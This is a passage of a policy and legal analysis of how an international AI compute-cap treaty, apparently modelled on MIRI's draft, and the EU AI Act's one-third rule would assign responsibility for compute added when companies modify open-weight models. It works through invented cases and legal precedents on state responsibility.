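### What "within its jurisdiction" covers

Neither Article IV nor the definitions in MIRI's draft explain what "jurisdiction" means. The earlier online version of *Article IV* has the same phrase. International lawyers generally use the word to mean a state's power to make and enforce law. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad, but it may not send inspectors or police into another country without that country's consent.

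On that understanding, a company that trains abroad falls under two jurisdictions. The state where it is registered and the state where the chips are can both make rules for it, and the second can also enforce them at the data centre. A literal reading of Article IV therefore requires both states to report the run and to prevent it if it exceeds the limit. But a government that wanted to avoid the duty could choose a narrower reading. The host state could say that the company is foreign, and the company's home state could say that the run took place elsewhere.

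The treaties on biological and chemical weapons are more explicit. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to prevent banned activities on its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the phrase "jurisdiction or control" for places where weapons are stored, and its Article VII then sets out three duties:

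- to prohibit banned activities by people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction
- not to permit them in any place under its control
- to extend its criminal law to its own nationals who commit them abroad

The word "control" covers places where a state holds actual power without ordinary legal title, such as territory its army occupies. Either convention's wording would cover a data centre in an occupied region, but under MIRI's phrase the occupying state could argue that the companies there are in another state's jurisdiction.

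For rented chips, the rule on nationals abroad matters more, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's version covers only individuals, not companies. A compute treaty should not copy this gap. Suppose a firm from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) trains a model in Malaysia. The UAE would have to make it a crime for Emirati citizens to take part, but many of the firm's engineers may hold other passports. The UAE could argue that a firm with its head office in Abu Dhabi acts on Emirati territory when it orders the run, but it would be simpler for the treaty to cover companies registered in each state as well as its nationals.

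### Four links, tested on four cases

A treaty could link a modification to a state through at least four facts: the location of the chips that perform the added compute, the country where the modifier is incorporated, who controls the modified weights, and the country where the finished model is first released. Controlling the weights means being able to copy them, delete them or decide who uses them. The table below shows which state each link gives in four invented cases.

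| Case | Chips | Incorporation | Control of the weights | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A UAE firm retrains a Chinese open-weight model on rented chips in Malaysia and publishes it on an American website | Malaysia | UAE | UAE | United States |
| The Canadian subsidiary of an American company modifies a model in Canada, and the parent keeps the weights and sells access | Canada | Canada | United States | United States |
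| A consortium trains one model with chips in Norway, Japan and Brazil, each member keeps a copy, and the Japanese member releases it | All three | One state, or none | All three | Japan |
| An Indian company fine-tunes an American model through the developer's API and sells the result in India | United States | India or the United States | United States | India |

In the Malaysian case, the host's inspectors can count the chips, check how long they ran and cut the power, but they may not know which base model the customer loaded. Without that, they can measure the added compute but not the total. The UAE can demand the firm's records and fine its managers, but it can't enter the data centre. The release link points to the United States, which had no part in the training and learned of it when the firm uploaded the file. China doesn't appear in the row because its developer only published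 the base model.

Release is generally the weakest basis for assigning a modification to a state. If a company kept a modified model for its own use and never released it, no state would be responsible for the added compute. A model published on the internet is also available everywhere at once, and its developer can choose which website hosts it.

The Canadian case is unclear even though the chips and the company that ran them are both in Canada, because the American parent may have chosen the base model, paid for the run and sent the engineers, and it ends up with the weights. If the United States claimed authority over the subsidiary for that reason, Canada might well object. American sanctions on Cuba reach the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and Canada responded by ordering companies there not to comply. Under MIRI's wording, the outcome would depend on which company "conducted"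 the run. If both did, both governments had a duty to prevent it.

International law usually treats a company as separate from its owners. The Commission's commentary makes an exception where this separation, the "corporate veil", is a mere device for fraud or evasion. That exception would let states ignore a subsidiary that was only a mailing address in a country outside the treaty, but a Canadian subsidiary with its own engineers and managers is a real company.

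In the consortium case, a link can make three states responsible and the breach can still go undetected. Suppose the members add 2×10^24 FLOP to a base model of 9×10^24, with 9×10^23 in Norway, 6×10^23 in Japan and 5×10^23 in Brazil. If each host enters its own share plus the inherited compute, they enter 9.9×10^24, 9.6×10^24 and 9.5×10^24. Each entry is below the cap of 10^25, but the finished model, at 1.1×10^25, is above it. Officials would have to combine the compute added to each model across states before comparing the model's total with the cap.

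If the members form a joint company, its place of incorporation identifies a single state. If they only sign a contract, there is no company registration to check, and the treaty would have to designate a member. European guidance usually designates the coordinator.

In the API case, the Indian company sends its training examples to the American developer's servers through an application programming interface. The developer's software trains the model on the developer's chips, and the company uses the result over the internet without receiving the weights. It is arguable whether the company is the modifier, because it chose the data and started the job, but the developer could have refused it. The developer also knows exactly how much compute the job used and how much had already been used to train the model, while nobody in India can verify either number.

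The modification is best attributed to the United States, because everything needed to measure or stop the run is there. The answer would be different if the Indian company rented bare chips in the United States, loaded open weights of its own choosing and took the modified model away, because the chip provider would know little beyond how many chips were rented and for how long, as in the Malaysian case. The treaty should therefore distinguish the two services by who holds the weights, not by what the seller calls its product.

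### Two states charged, or none

It does no harm if two states both have a duty to stop the same run. If Malaysia and the UAE both have to prevent a run over the cap, each is responsible for its own failure, and one may catch a run that the other misses. As with inherited compute, counting the run twice matters only if the treaty also limits each state's total, because 2×10^24 FLOP of actual training would then use up 4×10^24 FLOP of the two countries' combined limits. Even without such limits, there is a smaller risk that each government will assume the other is doing the checking.

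Gaps in responsibility are more serious than overlaps. If the treaty assigns responsibility only by where the chips are, a company can avoid it by renting chips in a country that has not joined. If it assigns responsibility only by where the company is incorporated, a company can register in such a country and train on chips inside the treaty area. The host state could switch the run off but would have no duty to do so. The second route is probably cheaper, since registering a company takes much less time and money than finding several hundred chips outside the treaty area.

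Taiwan would be a different kind of gap, because many governments do not recognise it as a state and it might not be able to join. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, and it could cover reports on training runs in Taiwan.

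### Rules for breaking the tie

If only one state is to bear the charge, the treaty needs a rule for choosing it.

**Assigning the compute to the state that hosts the chips** is the easiest rule to verify, because large clusters stay in one place. Under MIRI's draft, each state would have to register the location, type and number of the chips in them and update the register every 90 days. But Malaysia would be responsible for whatever its foreign customers trained. With a limited national compute budget, it would have to turn them away or reduce its own developers' share, and the customers would have a reason to look for hosts outside the treaty.

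One option is to count the added compute against the developer's home state. That state's company chose the run and gained from it, and every registered company has a home state. However, the home state would have to rely on the developer's own account of what happened in a data center its officials can't enter.

A treaty could assign the added compute to the state of whoever controls the modified weights. This works well for models that stay on private servers, like the one in the API case. If the modifier publishes the weights, however, the treaty would have to look back to whoever held them when the run ended. That will usually be the modifier, so in most cases the result is the same as assigning the compute to the state where the modifier is incorporated.

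**The host reports and the home state pays.** This rule gives each government the part of the job that it can do. In the Malaysian case it would work as follows:

1. The data-centre operator checks who the customer is and records the chips and hours used.
2. Malaysia sends the record to the treaty's agency and to the UAE.
3. The firm tells the UAE which base model it used, and the UAE works out the total.
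4. The UAE enters 2×10^24 FLOP of added compute in its ledger, with 1.1×10^25 as the model's total, and Malaysia enters nothing.

On these figures the model is over the cap, so the UAE should not have approved the run. The first three steps therefore have to happen before training starts, using an estimate of the compute, and again when training ends, using the actual amount.

MIRI's draft has several parts of such a system. It requires a report before a run that includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. A firm's home state can get these from the firm more easily than a landlord can. The American and Chinese inspectors who approve the run must be on site, which only the host can arrange. The draft lacks a link between the home and host governments. Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China,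 so the UAE would not automatically hear about a run that Malaysia reported. In the earlier version, the agency would not share such information unless it found a violation.

The rule would still need defaults. The host should be responsible for the compute if it can't identify the customer or if the customer's home state hasn't joined the treaty. A host such as Malaysia would then have a reason to check its customers and turn away anonymous ones. The host should also be responsible for any compute it fails to report, because a country that earns money from renting chips but isn't responsible for their use has little reason to keep accurate records.

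A gap remains when the host state is outside the treaty. The company's home state would still be responsible for the added compute, but the company's own report would be the only evidence of the amount. Each party could close most of this gap by forbidding its companies to rent large clusters in countries that send no reports, though the ban would be hard to enforce against a company willing to lie.

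The home state could also object that it is held responsible for a run it couldn't inspect. But it can require its companies to get approval before they rent chips abroad, and it can check a company's figure against the one in the host's report. A home state that could do neither would have a fair complaint.

The same rule can handle the other three cases. Canada would report the subsidiary's run and count the compute as its own, but if the subsidiary turned out to be a letterbox company, the United States would count it instead. The United States would both report and count the Indian company's fine-tuning. The consortium would have to name a lead member before Norway, Japan or Brazil let the run start. All three hosts would report their shares, and the lead member's home state would count the whole 2×10^24 as its own.

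## What the releasing state answers for

In the Malaysian case, China owed nothing for the added compute, because its developer had only published the base model. State A's developer likewise only published a model, trained with 9×10^24 FLOP. State B's developer later added 2×10^24, which took the model past the cap of 10^25, and State B is responsible for that run. It is less clear whether State A owes anything, since the run required weights that State A let its developer publish.

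### For and against charging State A

Until the weights were published, State A could have settled the matter alone by telling its developer to keep them on private servers, which would have left State B's developer with nothing to modify. No single government could do so afterwards. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer that releases weights can no longer revoke access or prevent misuse, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The argument suits his business, which sells access to closed models, but the technical point holds.

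State A's developer may also gain from compute it never paid for. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing K3's weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" belonging to other companies. He meant the servers on which those companies run K3 for customers, which a training cap wouldn't count. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made the broader claim to GZERO Media that the original company benefits from an ecosystem it did not have to build by itself. That ecosystem could include retraining. If a modifier publishes its methods or its new weights, State A's developer can use them in its next model, but it gains almost nothing from a modifier that keeps both private. The gain varies too much between modifiers to justify a general charge.

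The main objection to a charge is still that State A can neither see nor stop the later training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a study of options for the EU and the UK, argues that original developers are unlikely to predict every risky modification of their models, let alone guard against them all. The charge would also have no upper limit, so State A would probably stop its developers from publishing large models.

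### Aid or assistance

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles makes a state responsible for helping another state break international law if the helper knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice treated the article as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject.

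Article 16 covers help that one state gives another, so it fits open publication badly. State A's developer is a private company, and under the rules of attribution its decision to publish is not normally an act of State A. The downloader is also a company. State B's own wrongful act is its failure to prevent the run, and the weights did not help its government neglect inspections.

Knowledge is an even bigger obstacle. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that supplies aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully. The state must also have intended to facilitate the wrongful act, according to the commentary, but this goes further than the article's wording, and lawyers disagree about whether intent is necessary. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces substantial military and financial support, but the court did not find it complicit because nobody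 had proved that its leaders clearly knew, when they supplied the aid, that genocide was under way or about to begin. A government that lets a company publish a model's weights online knows much less than that. It can be sure that somebody will modify the model, but not that a particular state will fail to stop a run that exceeds the cap.

Publishing weights to everyone could probably meet the test only as a cover for delivering them to one state. Suppose State B's defence ministry tells State A's government that it plans to add 2×10^24 FLOP to the model, and State A has a government laboratory publish the weights so that the ministry can download them. State A has then acted through its own organ to help State B, knowing what State B planned. If both states have joined the treaty, the run would be wrongful whichever of them carried it out. But the commentary limits a helping state's responsibility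 to its own contribution, and State B would still answer for the run.

A private handover falls somewhere in between. Moonshot may have given Harvey K3's weights before their public release. If so, Moonshot knew who would retrain the model and perhaps how, but Beijing would know this only if Moonshot reported the handover.

### Due diligence

State A could also breach its own duty to take care, which international lawyers call due diligence. This is another best-efforts duty. The classic case is Corfu Channel (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, and the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

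State A could reply that the run took place on State B's territory. General international law therefore gives other states a weak claim, and a treaty would have to spell out what care a government owes before a release. That care should depend on the risk. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, judges of the law of the sea tribunal advised that riskier activities require more diligence, and that precautions that are adequate today may become inadequate as knowledge improves.

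A developer that releases open weights has to take nearly all its precautions before publication. Williams and colleagues list duties that regulators could impose on original developers, but many require control that a developer gives up by publishing. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own API can vet its customers, monitor what they train on, cut them off, and block any job above, say, 10 percent of the original training compute. It can do none of this once the weights are public. But before publication it can test how much further training improves the model, leave a safety margin for likely modifications, and forbid some modifications in its licence. A diligent State A would check that its developer had done these things and had counted its FLOP correctly. If State B's developer exceeded the cap anyway, State A would have broken no obligation.

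### When both states are careless

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, other states may hold any one of them responsible. An injured state cannot collect more than its total loss, and a state that pays may have a claim against the rest. In 1992, the International Court of Justice let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered together with Britain and New Zealand. An equivalent for compute would be a model over the cap that the ministries of State A and State B trained together.

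A careless release followed by a careless inspection is different, because each state has committed its own wrongful act. The Commission's commentary illustrates this with the Corfu Channel case. Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the ships. By the same reasoning, State A would remain responsible for an unlawful release and State B for missing the run that followed.

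None of this settles how much compute counts against each state. Article 47 determines whom a complaining state may pursue, but it has no method for dividing 2×10^24 FLOP between two countries. If states want to split the count, they have to write the shares into the treaty.

### Regulating original developers first

Domestic regulators face a similar choice between the companies that train large models and the companies that modify them. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to start with the original developers, who are generally well resourced and can take effective measures. Modifiers appear to number in the thousands and range from individuals to multinationals, so a regulator that covered all of them would need far more staff, and small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules. Modifiers often know too little about the base model to judge the effects of their changes.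 Many large developers already test for risky modifications and restrict them in their terms of use, so a law could build on existing practice.

They also find serious weaknesses in this approach. A regulator with power only over the original developer cannot act against a modifier who makes a model dangerous. Original developers might forbid all modification to protect themselves, and many of the possible duties are impractical for open models. They conclude that original developers will need rules, and that some modifiers may need them too if they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

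Between states, the reasons to start with the original developer are weaker. One European regulator could have authority over both companies, but State A's regulator has authority over only one of them. The number of runs to oversee is also less of a problem, because a treaty that ignores small modifications leaves each state with only a few large runs to watch.

### Reporting, refusing or sharing

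A treaty could require the releasing state to report the model's release and its compute, to block the release of models above a limit, or to take responsibility for a share of the compute that others add later.

The whole-history rule depends on reporting, which takes little effort. Before publication, State A would send the treaty's agency the model's FLOP, the counting method and the release date.

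China has a national system that comes close to this. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register exports of certain listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). They must state the recipient and the intended use, and give details of exports made without a contract, a category that ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the licensing of weights for use abroad as an example of what companies must register. The scope of the duty is unsettled, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin. A treaty would have to require the ministry to pass the figures to other governments.

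**A release limit** would let State A permit the training of a model but not its publication. China's ministries have proposed a similar rule, which would require an export licence for the core technology of any large model, including its weights, that meets one of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold, so the parameter count would matter more. Four Chinese models, including K3, exceed the parameter threshold. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

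The ministries want to protect intellectual property and state security, not to limit compute, and the draft has large exemptions. It excludes technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also report a plan to grant automatic licences for open-source releases. If these licences are easy to get, the limit may stop very few publications. The proposal was still pending on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

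The proposed export ban may already be changing firms' behaviour. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The timing is consistent with a response to the ban, although Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons.

A FLOP limit on releases is hard to set because methods that use little compute can improve a model a great deal. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most improvements made after training raised benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. With a fivefold gain, State A's model would perform like one trained with 4.5×10^25 FLOP. To keep the improved model equivalent to one trained with less than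 10^25 FLOP, State A could publish only models of 2×10^24 or less, and with a twentyfold gain only 5×10^23. These limits are too strict for a general rule, since the gains apply to particular benchmarks and some come from better prompts or surrounding software, which involve no training. Still, leaving room for the FLOP a modifier adds is not enough to keep the modified model equivalent to one under the cap.

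The third option, **a share of later compute**, works badly. Suppose State A bears 10 percent of the compute added by every foreign modification, and each modification adds 2×10^24 FLOP. Five modifications raise its entry from 9×10^24 to exactly 10^25 FLOP, and a sixth puts it in breach, although none of the six modified models contains the compute added to the others. If State A's share is subtracted from State B's entry, less of the added compute counts against State B when its developers modify foreign weights. If it isn't, the ledgers count some compute twice.

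A fixed surcharge at release would be more predictable. At 10 percent of the base model's compute, State A would enter 9.9×10^24 and stay legal whatever foreigners did afterwards. But this amounts to lowering the cap for published models to about 9.1×10^24, and the drafters could write that number into the treaty instead.

State A should answer for later compute only when its developer publishes the weights and then has a foreign subsidiary continue the training. Williams and colleagues warn about a similar loophole in domestic law and suggest regulating whoever holds economic authority over the work. Because one company is training its own model in two places, State A should enter all of the compute.

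### What MIRI's draft provides

The first five articles of the MIRI draft, which cover its purpose, definitions, governing bodies, training limits and chip register, have no rule on publishing weights. Article IV requires a report before a large training run, but the report's listed contents do not include any plan to publish the model. The treaty's technical body can ask for a copy of the finished model and pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but Article IV gives it no power to stop a release.

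Scher and colleagues rely on the post-training limit to prevent large modifications of public weights, which puts the burden on the modifying state. This is reasonable when the modifier is in a treaty state, because that government can inspect the chips, but it doesn't help when the modifier is elsewhere.

### The American debate over Chinese models

In 2026 the United States considered restricting the side that modifies the models. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with American technology. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot's release of K3 revived the idea. Moonshot published the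 weights on 27 July for developers everywhere to use, copy, modify and distribute, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Washington could therefore no longer affect the release, only what Americans did with the model.

GZERO Media reported that the White House was considering putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which it said would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The effect might have been smaller, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading a public file doesn't send the company anything. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, wrote to the administration opposing restrictions. They argued that a ban would weaken competition and leave critical technology with a few providers. Microsoft and Nvidia profit when customers run open models on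 their cloud services and chips.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had listed none of the developers over distillation by mid-October. Zhou's newsletter is not a strong source, since it calls Trump a former president, but a later report supports its account. In November the chairmen of two House committees were still urging a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. No general ban appears to have followed by early December.

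Congress has pursued narrower measures. One House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by Moonshot and other named companies, as well as "derivative models" substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits). Under that wording, the department probably couldn't use Tenet, because Harvey trained it from K3. Zhou stresses that the provision is not yet law.

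These measures would apply to companies that American officials can investigate and fine, so they would need no help from Beijing. But they would restrict purchase and use based on a model's origin, and Harvey could still add as much compute to K3 as it liked. A treaty that made the United States responsible for added compute would need a different kind of law, one that required companies to report each large run in advance and let officials stop it.

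### When one of the states is outside the treaty

A treaty doesn't bind a state that has not agreed to it. This affects both the duty over the added compute and how Article 16 applies.

| State A | State B | Who must prevent the run | Does Article 16 reach State A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | State B | Only if State A itself helps and knows |
| Party | Outside | Nobody | No, because State B has broken no obligation |
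| Outside | Party | State B | No, because the run would not be wrongful for State A |

If State A is outside the treaty, State B would not have State A's report. State B could estimate the base model's compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, if the developer published them. Otherwise the treaty could treat the undocumented model as already at the cap, which would limit State B's developers to changes too small to count toward it. That would be hard on honest modifiers but give foreign developers who want customers in treaty states a reason to disclose their figures.

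MIRI's draft doesn't require the estimate, because its post-training limit ignores inherited compute. A developer in a treaty state could therefore add up to 10^23 FLOP in one run to a model from outside. If that model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, no company in a treaty state could legally have trained it from scratch. Companies would then have a reason to move their largest runs outside the treaty states and publish the weights for everyone else. To discourage this, treaty states could forbid their companies to fund such runs or supply chips for them. Article I of the draft goes further and denies outsiders any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

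A US rule that took effect on 19 November shows how such pressure might work. It covers overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The article cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Other Chinese developers rely more on domestic chips, so losing overseas compute would probably affect them less.

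The case where State B is outside the agreement is more dangerous, and it is the best argument for a release limit. If State B's developer can use only 2×10^24 FLOP, State A's weights let it reach a total of 1.1×10^25, five and a half times what it could have done alone, and no government has a duty to stop it. Scher and colleagues quote the promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons, but consider it too weak for superintelligence. Their Article I instead requires each state to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against its development in countries outside the agreement. A lawyer could argue that allowing a large release impedes those measures, but a government that wanted to publish could easily reply that the article does not mention weights. An explicit limit on publication would remove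 the ambiguity. It should be lower than the training limit, because once the weights are public the treaty cannot restrict what developers in outside states add to them.

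## The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union already has a rule for when a company that retrains someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The rule binds companies rather than states, but it is in use, and treaty drafters will probably start from it. The AI Act of 2024 sets out the duties. The test for when they apply to a company that modifies a model comes from *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), in which the European Commission, the Union's executive, explained how it would apply the Act.

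### What providers have to do

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules, however much compute its training took. The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

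A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and classes it as having "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. This threshold equals the cap in the example of State A and State B, but in Europe a company may lawfully exceed it.

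The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies still have good reason to follow them, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025. Amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns modifiers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has published questions and answers on the rules. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these make a modifier's duties depend on how far it changed the model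 and who has operational control of the result. The office expects to work mainly through technical talks with companies, using its formal powers when talks fail.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Act's preamble, a company can modify a model into a new one, but the Act has no test for when this happens. The Commission wrote one in Section 3.2 of its guidelines, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrowed the idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

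A company can't easily tell whether a change is significant, so the Commission added a number as an "indicative criterion". The modifier counts as a provider if:

added compute > 1/3 × the base model's training compute

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which makes the copyright policy and the data summary worthwhile. If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission considers that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. These are sensible reasons for setting a threshold, but Section 3.2 contains no measurement that favours a third over a quarter or a half.

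The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Training on one trillion tokens of new text takes about 6×10^21 FLOP for a model with a billion parameters and about 2.5×10^23 for one with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters. A fixed limit between those two figures would make the company that modified the larger model a provider and exempt the company that modified the smaller one, though both had used the same data.

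In ordinary continued training, the parameter count appears in both the added compute and the base compute, so it cancels out. A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Inkling was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens, so another company would have to add about 15 trillion to become a provider.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft may have set a fixed limit instead. Some accounts put it at about 3×10^21 FLOP, but the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the draft as already setting the limit at a third of the original model's compute. If the limit was fixed, a company could have trained a billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens before reaching it, but a model of Inkling's size on only 12 billion tokens. State B's developer would have used more than 600 times that limit.

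**Further training by the original developer** never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. Under Section 2.2, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to it, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then used about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. An unrelated company that did this would have become the provider of a new model, because it would have added nearly as much compute as Moonshot used to train K2. For Moonshot, K2 and K2.5 would apparently count as one model.

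The original developer also remains responsible if it hires a foreign contractor, because the contractor would be acting on its behalf. If customers train a model through the developer's API, the Commission decides case by case who has modified it, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The American developer would therefore probably be responsible for the Indian company's fine-tuning, as it would be under the treaty rule proposed earlier.

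### When nobody has published the FLOP

A modifier needs to know how much compute was used to train the base model to apply the test, and EU law does not guarantee that it will find out. The European Commission's questions and answers list computational resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in the information that they must give to companies building on the model. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to write either document. State A's developer could therefore lawfully publish its weights without telling anyone how many FLOP it had used.

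If the modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, Section 3.2 substitutes a fixed threshold:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, if the base model has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, if it does not

Both substitutes assume that the base model only just qualified for its category, so they are usually stricter than a limit based on its actual compute. State B's 22 percent is not enough to make its developer a provider. If State A's developer had kept its total secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would have been 3.3×10^22, and the same run would have been sixty times that. The substitute gives modifiers a reason to choose base models with published figures, but it places the burden of secrecy on the modifier rather than on the developer who withheld the figure.

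This will rarely happen with large open-weight models, because a modifier that knows roughly how many tokens the developer used can make its own estimate.

### What a new provider owes

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it used. The Commission took this limit from the Act's preamble. The limit is fair because a company that downloaded the weights may know very little about the original training data.

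The limit gives less protection when the base model has systemic risk. If a modifier passes the one-third threshold on such a model, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk under Section 3.2.2, so the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it. A company that adds 1.1×10^25 FLOP to a base model trained with 3×10^25 would have these duties. If it added 9×10^24, the amount State A's developer used for its entire model, it would not be a provider.

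Providers that placed models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a company that has significantly changed one of these models since August 2025 does not seem to share this grace period, at least for its modification. The modifier could therefore have to provide documentation two years before the original developer does.

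### Companies outside the Union

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it, unless its model is free and open-source and has no systemic risk. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail the open-source condition because it requires some users to obtain separate commercial licences, which disqualifies a model.

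Companies can place a model on the market by offering it through an API, selling an app that contains it, or uploading it to a public library from which Europeans can download it. The UAE firm that trained a model in Malaysia and published it on an American website would therefore fall under the Act if its modification passed the one-third threshold, and the Commission would not need to know which country the chips were in.

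Release is a poor way to decide which state is responsible for a modification, as the earlier cases showed, but it suits a regulator that controls access to a market. The Commission can order a provider to recall its model from the EU and threaten a fine that a company with European customers would take seriously.

An original developer can avoid the European rules by excluding its model from the EU. Section 3.1.3 covers a developer that supplies a model outside the Union to another company, which builds it into a product and sells it in the EU. The original developer is normally still the model's provider. But if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products, the Commission treats the company that sells the product there as the provider instead.

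This shift does not depend on added compute. If a developer in State A excludes the EU in its licence, and a company in State B puts the unmodified model into a tutoring app for European schools, the company becomes the provider. It also seems worse off than a company that modifies the model heavily, because the limit on a modifier's duties does not obviously apply to it. It might have to summarise training data that it has never seen.

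The clause has no equivalent in a treaty on compute. A developer can refuse to sell in Europe, and its home state can accept that, but a state that has joined a training-compute cap can't exempt itself by forbidding foreigners to use its models.

### Who notifies the Commission about State B's model

Suppose State A and State B are both outside the EU, and a developer in each offers its model to Europeans for download. State A's model, at 9×10^24 FLOP, is general-purpose but below the threshold for systemic risk. State B's developer modified that model using 2×10^24 FLOP, so it did not become a provider, which would have required more than 3×10^24.

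The finished model's cumulative training compute is nevertheless above 10^25 FLOP. Under Annex A.1 of the guidelines, this figure includes the compute used to train any existing weights the developer started from. The total is therefore 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the same as under a whole-history rule.

The Annex excludes some compute that Aguirre's method counts. A company that distils a model does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does have to count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, including discarded ones, if the answers are not public. Every operation counts equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, so State A's developer could not reduce its total by converting 8-bit operations into a smaller number of 32-bit ones.

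The modified model has crossed the threshold by the Annex's count, and a provider must notify the Commission when its model does so. But neither company seems to be the modified model's provider. State B's developer used less than a third of the original model's training compute. State A's developer must track its own compute throughout its model's life, but this does not include an unrelated company's training run, so its model is still at 9×10^24.

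The table compares this result with other cases. All figures are in FLOP, and all the models are on the EU market.

| Base model | Added compute | Share of base | Total | Is the modifier a provider? | Who must notify the Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 22% | 1.1×10^25 | No | Apparently nobody |
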